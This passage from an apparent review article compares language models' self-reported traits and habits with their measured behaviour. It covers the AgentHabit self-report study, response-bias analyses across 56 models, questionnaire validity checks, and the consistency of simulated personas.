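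The researchers also checked whether each model gave more supportive advice on the statements it endorsed more strongly. The relation was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative. They interpret the negative slopes as a sign that the relation is unreliable rather than consistently inverse.

The prompt required models to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences, because most of them otherwise listed the merits of both actions. This reasonably imitates a user who insists on a clear answer. But a model's description of itself as cautious may refer to the hedged advice it usually gives, which the test does not allow. The study also has no equivalent comparison for people, because the 550 participants chose between actions but did not rate the statements.

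### Recorded behaviour in everyday tasks

Advice in a two-sentence reply is a narrow sample of what a model does. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined how models carry out whole tasks as agents, with access to web search, a code-execution tool and a simulated user who answers questions and asks for revisions. For example, when a parent asked how to limit a child's tablet use, Claude first asked which device it was, while GPT gave instructions for several devices.

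Three of the researchers and three language models separately read 408 task records and proposed ways in which agents differ. The researchers merged these into 23 behaviours, each with three to five possible labels. One behaviour is how an agent revises its work after criticism. The agent may admit its mistake, explain the change without accepting fault, mention the change without giving a reason, or hand over a new version without comment.

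The main dataset has 4,644 records, from 18 recent models performing 86 new tasks three times each. The models include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. An LLM judge labelled each record three times without knowing which model had produced it. When at least two of three human annotators agreed on a label, the judge gave the same label 84% of the time. Pairs of annotators agreed on only 63% of labels on average, so some of the distinctions are hard to apply.

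A model's profile is the frequency of each label across its tasks. To test whether the profiles depend on particular tasks, Song and colleagues built one profile from a random subset of tasks and searched for the closest match among profiles built from the rest.

| Share of tasks in the subset | Matched to the same model | Matched to the same model family |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (one task) | 42% | 64% |
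| 10% | 80% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 100% |

Random guessing would find the right model less than 10% of the time. Behaviour on nine tasks is therefore enough to recognise most models on the other 77, so random behaviour alone does not explain why a self-report fails to match these profiles. However, the test covers the profile as a whole, so a few distinctive habits could identify a model even if its other behaviours varied from task to task.

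### What the models called typical

Fourteen of the models then answered a multiple-choice question about each behaviour, ten times with the options in different orders. The options were the definitions behind the judge's labels, so the self-reports and the behaviour ratings used almost the same wording. The models were instructed to report what they usually do in open-ended tasks, not what an ideal assistant should do.

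A model's most frequent answer matched its most frequent behaviour in 50.9% of cases, compared with 33.3% for random answers. The random figure is higher than the roughly 25% expected from a single guess because ten random answers often produce a tie, which counts as a match if any of the tied options is right. Agreement was lowest for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 8 of 23 behaviours (34.8%), and highest for GPT-5.6 Terra, at 16 (69.6%).

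The next table gives some of the most popular answers, averaged over the 14 models.

| Behaviour | Share of self-reports | Share of task records |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes the answer around the user's circumstances | 100% | 96% |
| States its conclusion with relevant uncertainty | 100% | 31% |
| Explains conflicting requirements and offers an alternative | 100% | 43% |
| Admits its mistake when revising | 96% | 23% |
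| Asks the user questions both before and after its first answer | 91% | 16% |
| Shows no check of its first result | 76% | 60% |
| Applies earlier requirements inconsistently | 68% | 27% |

Admitting a mistake was the most common self-report for all 14 models (tied in one case) but the most common behaviour for only one. Many of the popular answers describe a good assistant, but the last two do not, so Song and colleagues do not claim a general bias towards desirable answers.

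### Random answers as a baseline

The comparison with 33.3% shows that self-reports contain some information about how models behave, but not that they contain information about the particular model that produced them. Nearly every model tailors its answers to the user, so a self-report of doing so will usually be accurate, but it would be just as accurate for almost any other model.

In an appendix, Song and colleagues report a stricter test, which compares each model's self-report with the behaviour of the other 13 models. The two matched 48.7% of the time, 2.2 percentage points less often than self-reports matched the models' own behaviour. The standard error of that difference, calculated from the 14 individual results, is about 2.7 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. For seven models, the self-report matched the model's own behaviour better than it matched the others'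 behaviour. For six it matched worse, and for one it matched equally well.

| Model | Match with its own behaviour | Match with other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.6% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.2% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.2% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 43.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.8% | 46.2% |

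Claude Opus 5 is the best candidate for real self-knowledge. Its answers match its own behaviour fairly well and other models' behaviour badly, which would be unlikely if it were only describing a typical assistant. But each model answered only 23 questions, so each agreement figure has a standard error of roughly 10 points. Claude Opus 5's gap between the two matches is also the largest of 14, so it is probably partly due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's agreement is high, at 65.2%, but most of it reflects behaviour that is common among the models.

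The right baseline depends on the purpose. Someone with access to only one model who wants to know whether it will search the web can use an accurate self-report, even if the same answer is true of competing models. For someone choosing between models, the relevant figure is the 2.2 points. An alternative for either purpose is to assume that the model behaves like other models. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the behaviour profiles of any two of the 14 models scored 0.80 on average, while a model's self-report and its own behaviour scored 0.48.

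The similarity score of 0.48 understates how informative the self-reports are. A model that does something in 60% of tasks may choose that answer all ten times, and the similarity measure penalises this. Random answers, which spread evenly over the options, scored higher, at 0.58. Comparing each model's most frequent answer with its most frequent behaviour avoids this problem, but it also gives little sign that models know how they differ from one another.

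### Questionnaires and the probability of everyday replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison led by AgentHabit's first author, Woojung Song, used neither forced choices nor judges. It measured the probability a model assigns to each of five prepared replies to 104 real requests for help or advice. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking and had completed questionnaires on personality and values. A reply counted as agreeable if agreeable people tended to identify with it.

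The study ranked traits from strongest to weakest within each of eight open-weight models. It did the same for ten values, such as benevolence and power.

| Rankings compared | Values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

These correlations show whether two methods agree on a model's strongest traits, not whether they rank models in the same order. A ranking of five traits is also very coarse, and the results for individual models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. On average, the two questionnaires still agreed with each other but not with behaviour, which is a familiar pattern. In people, questionnaire scores predicted which replies new participants identified with, so the two methods are related.

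In Song and colleagues' analysis of individual items, the trait or value that an item belonged to explained about half of the variation in the models' questionnaire ratings, but no more of the variation in reply probabilities than random labels would. The researchers suspected that models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and answer related items alike. To test this, they rewrote the items to be less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation explained by the Big Five fell in all eight models, from 49% to 24% overall. The drop for values was smaller and not statistically significant.

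If a model's probabilities for replies tagged with the same trait have nothing in common, their average is a very unreliable measure of that trait, and no questionnaire could agree with it closely. The probability of a fixed text depends heavily on its length and wording, which may obscure the trait. Adjusting for length did not remove the gap between the two kinds of agreement. But the trait signal was weak to begin with, since the value tags explained only 8% of the variation when the researchers scored the same replies by people's ratings.

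### Reference letters, housing and moral advice

Jung and colleagues matched questionnaires to tasks more loosely, by subject. They paired a sexism questionnaire with reference letters for men and women, and counted stereotyped words. They paired a racism questionnaire with housing recommendations for users who differed only in race, and measured whether white users got recommendations for better-off neighbourhoods. They paired a questionnaire on moral values with advice on everyday dilemmas.

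The questionnaire scores correlated with one another as they do in people. Across the 17 models, sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, respect for authority correlated with a protective form of sexism at 0.43, and concern for fairness correlated with hostile sexism at −0.37. With so few models, each of these correlations could be due to chance. Across 16 models, both sexism and racism scores correlated negatively with behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and generosity in women's letters.

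Each question differs substantially from its task, which weakens the comparison. A model could reject the claim that women seek power over men and still have learned from human letters to call women warm. Larger models tended to score lower on the questionnaire but show more bias in the housing task, possibly because they know more about the neighbourhoods. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about sensitive opinions trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. They also found that some models changed most of their answers when the options appeared in reverse order, with Qwen 2.5 7B keeping only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

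### Tasks tested on people first

Researchers can partly test whether a scenario measures the intended trait by giving it to people before models. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, wrote short decision tasks and kept only those that correlated with people's scores on a Big Five questionnaire. In one task, the respondent is buying a plain but functional cup for 99 points and must say how much more they would pay for artistic decoration, and why. An LLM judge scores the decision and explanation together for interest in art, a part of openness.

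After three rounds of revision, 11 tasks remained, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.54 in samples of 47 or 94 Chinese-speaking participants. When the researchers combined tasks by trait, the task scores correlated with the questionnaire at 0.38 to 0.56, and each correlated most strongly with its own trait. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected and revised the tasks to produce them. Still, they provide a rough human benchmark for how well the questionnaire and the tasks agree in models.

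Yang and colleagues gave the questionnaire and the tasks to 14 models in separate conversations. Their main measure is the average squared difference between the two scores, after adjusting the judge's scores to the human distribution. It was 0.445 for people and higher for 11 of the 14 models, up to 2.17 for MiniMax M2.5. The tiny Qwen3 1.7B had the lowest value, 0.189, and scored close to the middle of the scale on most traits by both methods. The researchers note that a small difference does not indicate a consistent personality. For the seven models that also took both parts in one conversation, the average fell from 0.890 to 0.419, which fits the evidence that answering a questionnaire primes later behaviour.

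This measure concerns level. Correlating the published scores across the 14 models shows how well self-reports rank them.

| Trait | Average self-report | Average task score | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.35 | 2.92 | −0.16 |
| Agreeableness | 4.12 | 3.51 | −0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.03 | 3.25 | 0.45 |
| Neuroticism | 2.16 | 3.18 | −0.42 |
| Openness | 4.03 | 4.08 | 0.07 |

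The average correlation is −0.03. The correlation for conscientiousness reaches the range found in people, but none of the correlations is statistically significant, which with 14 models would require a value beyond about 0.53 in either direction. The models describe themselves as much less neurotic than their decisions suggest, and those that claim the least neuroticism do not behave less neurotically than the others.

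Correlations within the questionnaire are far higher. Across the same 14 models, self-reported agreeableness correlates with self-reported conscientiousness at 0.90, and self-reported neuroticism correlates with those two traits at −0.73 and −0.89, respectively. The task scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate at only 0.28. This pattern is close to the invented matrix in which method variance dominates. At one extreme, GLM-5's self-ratings are 4.97 for conscientiousness, 4.89 for agreeableness and 1.08 for neuroticism. At the other, Qwen3 1.7B's are exactly 3.00 for all three.

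## Response bias as the main source of differences among 56 models

In ActTraitBench, self-reported agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism were so closely correlated that a single response bias may have produced all three. Survey researchers have found two such biases in people. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, and socially desirable responding is the tendency to choose answers that make a good impression. On a questionnaire with mostly forward-keyed items (those on which agreement indicates a high level of the trait), acquiescence would raise neuroticism scores along with the others. Models that scored high on the other traits scored low on neuroticism, so socially desirable responding fits the pattern better.

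In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) compared 56 models and concluded that most of the variation between them comes from response bias rather than traits. Earlier studies had found signs of both in smaller sets of models.

### Agreement with opposite statements

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared the models' answers with those of about a million people. They reversed the ratings of the reverse-keyed items, then subtracted the average for those items from the average for the forward-keyed ones. A consistent respondent scores near zero, while one who strongly agrees with everything scores 5 − 1 = 4. The average person scored near zero. GPT-4 scored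 0.6, higher than 89% of people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5 and often agreed with both a statement and its opposite.

In a second experiment, the models answered the BFI-2 as 100 different personas. Unlike people's answers, theirs did not group cleanly into the five expected traits. Cronbach's alpha was still at least 0.90 for GPT-4, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of a sound scale. The five-trait model reached at most 0.58 for GPT-4 on a fit index where 0.95 is acceptable. People also fell short of that threshold, reaching only 0.71 on a similar questionnaire.

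Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, also failed to recover the human structure, using a six-trait questionnaire and several hundred runs each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had to exclude a newer version of GPT-4 because it gave the same answer to some items in every run. The runs differed only in temperature and random sampling, which may be too little variation to reveal any trait.

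Models do not always lean towards agreement. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models thousands of questions about legal texts, first with two neutral options and then in yes/no form. In English, all five accepted the first option less often when they had to answer "yes" to it. GPT-4o chose it 2,129 times out of 3,394 when the options were neutral, but answered "yes" to it 1,249 times.

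Braun describes this as a bias towards the word "no", but a tendency to reject the suggested option fits the counts better. A further version asked whether the model *disagreed* with the first option, so "no" meant accepting it. Based on its neutral choices, GPT-4o would have answered "no" 2,129 times, but it did so 1,476 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than expected from their neutral choices.

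### Socially desirable answers

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many items of a 100-item Big Five questionnaire a model saw at once. These are GPT-4's average scores on the five-point scale:

| Trait | One question at a time | 20 questions at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
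| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Scores on every trait shifted in the direction that people generally admire, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Salecha and colleagues think that the models recognise a personality test and adjust their answers. When shown five questions, GPT-4 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling it that the questions came from a personality survey had about the same effect on its scores as showing it five questions.

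Acquiescence alone cannot explain why GPT-4's scores shifted as the number of questions grew. If GPT-4 had simply agreed more, reverse-keying every item would have reversed the shift, but the shift only shrank from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations.

More recent models can also inflate their scores. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families play 50 personas, answering once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On a rating scale, scores shifted significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. The researchers then paired statements of nearly equal desirability and asked the models which one described the persona better. In this format, only four of the 45 shifts were significant.

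The paired format recovered the assigned traits somewhat less well, although it collected half as many answers (30 comparisons instead of 60 ratings). Because the models were told to look good, the experiment shows how far they can distort a profile on a rating scale, not how much they do so without that instruction.

### A response model with trait and bias

Meyer and colleagues treated each of the 56 models as one respondent, with no persona and a temperature of zero. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary and included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok 4.2. The main questionnaire was the 300-item IPIP-NEO, which Serapio-García and colleagues also used, and they presented each item in a new conversation. For comparison, Meyer and colleagues used existing answers from 20,993 people.

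Their response model is a simple case of the trait-method-error model, with response bias as the method effect:

answer = midpoint + k × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

Here k is 1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and the midpoint of a five-point scale is 3. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A more neurotic respondent rates the first item higher and the second lower, whereas a respondent who favours high numbers rates both higher.

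The correlation between a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item, before any recoding, shows whether trait or bias varies more:

1. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, so the forward average is trait + bias.
2. The reverse average is 6 − trait + bias.
3. Bias moves the two averages in the same direction and the trait moves them in opposite directions. Their covariance across respondents is therefore the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait.
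4. If trait and bias are unrelated, each average has a variance equal to the sum of the two.
5. Dividing the covariance by that sum gives the correlation:

correlation = (bias variance − trait variance) ÷ (bias variance + trait variance)

The correlation is positive when bias varies more than the trait and negative when the trait varies more. Adding 1 and halving the result gives the share that is due to bias:

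bias share = bias variance ÷ (bias variance + trait variance) = (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

For neuroticism, the correlation was 0.68 across the models and −0.82 across people. The bias share is (1 + 0.68) ÷ 2 = 84% for models and (1 − 0.82) ÷ 2 = 9% for people.

The same two averages give estimates for a single respondent. Half the difference between them, added to the midpoint, estimates the trait. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias. Here are two invented models:

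| | Forward average | Reverse average | Estimated neuroticism | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | +1.0 |
| Model B | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 |

On a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, Model A would look far more neurotic than Model B, scoring 4.2 to B's 2.4. With only reverse-keyed items, B would look far more neurotic, with a recoded score of 6 − 2.0 = 4.0 to A's 6 − 3.8 = 2.2. With equal numbers of each, both would score 3.2. The two models do not differ in neuroticism, but a researcher could make either one appear more neurotic by choosing the items.

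### Bias shares for the Big Five

The next table applies the formula to all five traits. Meyer and colleagues report ranges of 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people, which match the figures in the table apart from rounding.

| Trait | Correlation, models | Bias share, models | Correlation, people | Bias share, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 | 86.5% | −0.73 | 13.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 82% | −0.74 | 13% |
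| Extraversion | 0.81 | 90.5% | −0.75 | 12.5% |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | 80.5% | −0.69 | 15.5% |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 84% | −0.82 | 9% |

Five of the 56 models, including the smallest Llama 3.2 model, gave the same answer to all 300 items. Without them, the correlations fall to between 0.55 and 0.74, but the bias shares are still about 78% to 87%. With all 56 models included, the 95% interval for agreeableness, the trait with the lowest bias share, is 71% to 88%. The intervals are probably too narrow because the sample includes closely related models, such as the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Even so, the gap between models and people is too large for sampling error to explain.

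Negation could have produced the same pattern, since reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which language models sometimes mishandle. Leaving out the reverse-keyed items with negation changed the correlations by no more than 0.08.

Some models were biased towards high numbers and others towards low ones, whereas acquiescence would have biased nearly all of them in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues also found that a model's bias was stable across questionnaires, so random noise does not explain it. They do not know what causes the bias, but they doubt that it comes from training models to please users.

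### Larger and proprietary models

Among the 46 open-weight models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the amount of bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait. None of these correlations was significant, although with 46 models a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant. Model size explains at most about 6% of the variation in bias within this sample.

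Proprietary models had less bias than open-weight ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their median bias matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the human median for openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues consider these ten models too few for firm conclusions. The labs have released stronger models since the researchers collected the answers in April and May 2026.

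To show how the bias affects a whole profile, the researchers scored each model twice on 14 personality and risk instruments, once using only forward-keyed items and once using only reverse-keyed items. The average bias was 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.09 for the average human profile. The human figure understates the bias of individual people, because averaging thousands of people cancels out opposite biases. Comparing the models with individual human profiles would be fairer.

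### Reverse keying and internal consistency

Meyer and colleagues added 24 instruments from an earlier study of risk-taking in 1,507 people. With the five Big Five scales, this made 29 instruments, 26 of them self-report scales and three behavioural tasks. Some had no reverse-keyed items, while others had half their items reverse-keyed.

In a behavioural task, keying depends on where the options appear. If the riskier lottery is option A in some problems and option B in others, a risk-seeking model has to switch letters to keep choosing it, while a model biased toward the letter B will choose the risky lottery in some problems and the safe one in the rest.

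The researchers measured each instrument's internal consistency as the average correlation between its items after recoding, which Cronbach's alpha is also based on. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and internal consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero.

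This follows from the response model when bias outweighs trait. After reverse-keyed items are recoded, bias makes items with the same keying correlate positively and items with opposite keying correlate negatively. Ten items, five of them reverse-keyed, form 20 pairs with the same keying and 25 with opposite keying, so bias alone would produce a slightly negative average correlation. One behavioural task had an alpha of −0.52. The correlation of −0.95 is therefore not separate proof that bias dominates, but it extends the Big Five result to 24 more instruments and a second subject.

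The pattern held in all ten ways of presenting the items, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. These ways included showing earlier items and answers, reading the model's answer probabilities directly, and reversing the order of the scale. The correlation was also nearly the same for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

A high alpha on a mostly forward-keyed scale is therefore not evidence that the scale measures a trait in models. Kocielnik and colleagues argued that their Big Five scales were reliable because alpha was acceptable, but the same problem applies unless those scales had nearly equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items.

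Behavioural tasks did no better than questionnaires. On the balanced tasks, internal consistency was near zero or negative, and Meyer and colleagues suggest that tasks may be even more open to bias than self-reports. The evidence comes from only three tasks, though, and one of them, a set of choices between gambles, is flawed because the position of the risky option was tied to whether the gamble involved gains or losses. People often avoid risk with gains and accept it with losses, and a model that did the same would appear inconsistent without favouring any answer letter. Still, the study shows that researchers cannot assume a task is free of response bias just because it records choices.

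### Variation that the bias share leaves out

The bias share describes raw answers, not the final scores on a balanced questionnaire. If p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items, then apart from noise

score = trait + (1 − 2p) × bias

The neuroticism scale has 27 reverse-keyed items out of 60, so p is 0.45 and the bias enters the score with a weight of 0.1. Squaring that weight reduces the variance due to bias to a hundredth. With a bias share of 84%, bias then contributes 0.84 parts of the variance in scores and the trait contributes 16, so bias accounts for about 5% of their combined variance. On a scale with no reverse-keyed items, it would account for 84%.

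This limits how much of the weak agreement between methods response bias can explain. If only 16% of the variance in a questionnaire score comes from the trait, the score's correlation with even a perfect behavioural measure can be at most √0.16 = 0.40. That limit would be a serious problem for scales in which nearly all items point the same way, but a much smaller one for balanced scales or studies that change the order of the options. For example, response bias is an unlikely explanation for the weak agreement in AgentHabit, because Song and colleagues shuffled the answer options.

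The formula's "trait" component also includes anything else that moves forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers in opposite directions. A model that presents itself as calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", as a calm respondent would. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that socially desirable responding counts as trait variance in their analysis. The remaining 10% to 19% may therefore overstate how much the models differ in the Big Five.

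Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found evidence of such content-related tendencies in 50 models and 45 questionnaires. One dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores between models. It ran from models that more readily endorsed statements about inner experience to models that more readily endorsed socially desirable ones. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were far apart on this dimension, so it does not simply separate companies.

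A preference for high or low numbers regardless of content would not distinguish items by their meaning in this way. But people's ratings of the items' meaning explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly the items were related to the dimension. Response bias and noise could each account for part of the rest.

The bias share also leaves out variation due to the prompt. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tested 13 small open-weight models, rewording the persona, the item and the task instruction without changing their meaning, and also changing the symbols for the options. In most models, changes to the instruction and the symbols shifted the answers more than changes to the persona or the item. Meyer and colleagues checked that their main pattern holds when the prompt changes, but a particular model's estimated trait and bias might change.

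### Small trait differences and shared levels

A bias share can be high because bias varies a lot or because the trait varies little. In people, the split for neuroticism is 9 parts bias to 91 parts trait. Suppose a group of people had ordinary response biases but differed only about one-seventh as much in neuroticism as people usually do. Their trait variance would be about 1.7 parts instead of 91, and their bias share would be 9 ÷ 10.7 = 84%, the same as for the models.

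Both causes seem to be at work in the 56 models, which differ widely in bias but little in trait. For the proprietary models, the narrow range of traits may matter more. Their typical bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness was no larger than a typical person's, yet models with higher forward averages still tended to have higher reverse averages. Similar training could have given the models similar traits, and if so, better questionnaires would not find large differences between them.

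Like a correlation, the share does not measure the level of a trait that all models have in common. In this study, most models scored near the midpoint on every trait. That level may depend on the procedure, because the models saw one item at a time. In the experiment by Salecha and colleagues, GPT-4's scores were also closest to the midpoint under that condition.

The result applies to models in their default state. Serapio-García and colleagues had GPT-4o play different characters while answering the same 300 items, and found very high alphas. Response bias cannot produce alphas that high on a nearly balanced questionnaire, so the traits GPT-4o portrayed must have differed substantially between characters.

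Finally, the analysis compares items within one instrument at a time, so it covers only one kind of method variance. It does not show whether a trait estimate would agree with an observer's rating or with behaviour once the bias is removed. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared five instruments by using each to measure five models' preferences among 15 outcomes. The part of a model's preferences that stayed the same across instruments made up 2.7% of the variance, while the part that changed with the instrument made up 18.6%. The instrument mattered far more than the model here as well, although the study covered very few models and measured preferences rather than personality traits.

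### Stable differences after removing bias

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. The resulting profiles were repeatable enough to identify the model that produced them. The profiles may well reflect real differences, but response bias would also make a model recognisable. The invented Models A and B, for example, have identical neuroticism but can be told apart by their preference for high or low numbers.

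*Machine individuality* offers better evidence of stable differences because it separates bias from a model's reactions to particular content. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or masculine each word is. With five ratings of each word per model and scale, this came to about 75 million ratings. (Wulff is also an author of the study of 56 models.) They split each rating as follows:

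rating = overall average + word + model bias + model-by-word difference + noise

The word term is the part of a rating that all the models share. The bias term is a model's tendency to give high or low ratings to everything. The model-by-word term, which is the part of interest, is how models differ on particular words apart from that tendency. For example, two models might give the same average rating for masculinity, while one consistently rates "engine" as more masculine and "poem" as less masculine than the other does.

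Model-by-word differences accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, compared with 32.1% for agreement among the models. Their share ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. In simulated data without these differences, the same analysis estimated their share at less than 0.033%.

The differences were also related across scales. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's unusual ratings on one scale from its unusual ratings on the other 13. Depending on the model, these predictions explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as predictions based on other models' ratings.

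This is compatible with the result for the 56 models. Meyer and colleagues' response model has no term for a stable reaction to a particular item, so it treats such reactions as noise, which the bias share excludes. At a temperature of zero, sampling adds little randomness, so much of this "noise" may be the kind of difference that Kriegmair and Wulff measured. However, a reaction to one word or item is narrower than a trait, which must affect answers to many related items in the same way.

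The five repetitions also used identical prompts, so some of the 16.9% could be a model's reaction to the wording of the instructions. All the evidence comes from numerical ratings of single words. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences would persist when the words appear in context or predict anything a model does.

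## Strong agreement across methods in simulated personas

Models seem to differ little in personality by default, but one model can play characters who differ a great deal. Serapio-García and colleagues used such characters mainly to compare two questionnaires. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria to 275 personas and three methods, and found substantial agreement among the methods.

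Zhang and colleagues studied user simulators, models that play the user of a chatbot so that developers can train or test it without recruiting people. Developers can compare a simulated Sheldon Cooper with viewers' impressions of the character, but nobody knows the personality of an anonymous chat user. The researchers therefore asked whether a simulated user at least behaves as it describes itself.

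### Three methods and six narrow traits

The six traits come from the BFI-2, which Soto and John designed with three narrower traits under each of the Big Five. Zhang and colleagues kept the ones they thought a chat could reveal: assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. The last two both belong to openness, and the others each come from a different Big Five trait. Three methods each give a score from 1 to 5 on every trait:

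- Self-report. The persona rates 18 statements, three per trait. It does this five times with the statements in a different order, and the median counts.
- Scenario choices. The persona chooses what to do in 30 everyday situations, five per trait. Every option has a fixed score, so this method needs no judge.
- Open answers. The persona responds to 18 prompts, three per trait, by recounting things it has done. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores each answer three times against a rubric. On one assertiveness prompt, a persona that almost never states its view scores 1, and one that keeps persuading others when they disagree scores 5.

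The last two methods measure behaviour only loosely, because neither records what the simulator does while it talks to a chatbot. An open answer is an invented story about the persona's past, so it is another kind of self-description. The three methods differ from one another more than two questionnaires do, but less than a questionnaire differs from a record of behaviour.

Of the 275 personas, 75 are well-known figures (40 fictional and 35 real) from the Personality Database, a website where visitors vote on personalities. The other 200 come from WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of people's conversations with chatbots. Each of these personas is based on one conversation with at least eight user messages. Four open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Hy3-preview, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b) played every persona under several kinds of prompt.

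### Agreement between the three methods

These are the average correlations across personas between two measures of the same trait:

| Methods compared | Personality Database | WildChat | LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report and scenario choices | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Self-report and open answers | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Scenario choices and open answers | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The third row is approximate, calculated from the averages that Zhang and colleagues report across all three pairs of methods (0.73, 0.69 and 0.61).

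The two behavioural measures agree less with each other than either does with self-report. This would happen if all three reflected the same profile and self-report had the least random error. The lower error is plausible because self-report combines five attempts. In the Personality Database set, 61% of self-report scores were identical across all five attempts.

All of these correlations are higher than the averages that Connelly and Ones found for people.

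The methods agreed less well on the level of a trait. Zhang and colleagues measured this with Lin's concordance coefficient, which is lower than an ordinary correlation if one method gives higher or more widely spread scores than the other. For self-report and open answers, it was 0.59 in the Personality Database set, 0.49 in WildChat and 0.42 in LMSYS. *Measure what Matters* (2025) reports a larger mismatch for the trait honesty-humility. The default model scored 1.85 standard deviations from the average persona in scenarios, but only 0.47 in a questionnaire.

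### The cells of the matrix

Six traits and three methods give 18 scores and 153 correlations between them. Zhang and colleagues computed a separate matrix for every combination of model and prompt, which makes 20 for the Personality Database set and 16 for each of the others. Their appendix gives summary figures for the matrices instead of the individual correlations. For the Personality Database set, it reports how often a same-trait correlation met each of Campbell and Fiske's first three requirements:

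| Kind of cell | Correlations per matrix | Result for the same-trait correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 18 | Average 0.73; significantly above zero in 99% of tests |
| Different traits, different methods | 90 | Higher than these in 79% of tests |
| Different traits, same method | 45 | Higher than these in 71% of tests |

In this set, 68% of the 360 tests met all three requirements, compared with 75% of the 288 tests in WildChat and 63% of the 288 in LMSYS.

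Each same-trait correlation is compared with 20 others, ten of each kind. Assuming that passing means exceeding all 20, only about 5% of tests would pass if same-trait correlations were no higher than the rest. The observed rates are far higher, and a response bias that raised or lowered all six traits together could not produce them.

Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test in all three sets. Creative imagination did worst in the Personality Database set, where its agreement across methods exceeded the competing correlations from different methods in 33% of tests and those from the same method in 18%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to method variance. But creative imagination and intellectual curiosity are both aspects of openness, so they should correlate even when measured perfectly. They are the only such pair among the six traits, and they were the two weakest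 traits in WildChat and LMSYS.

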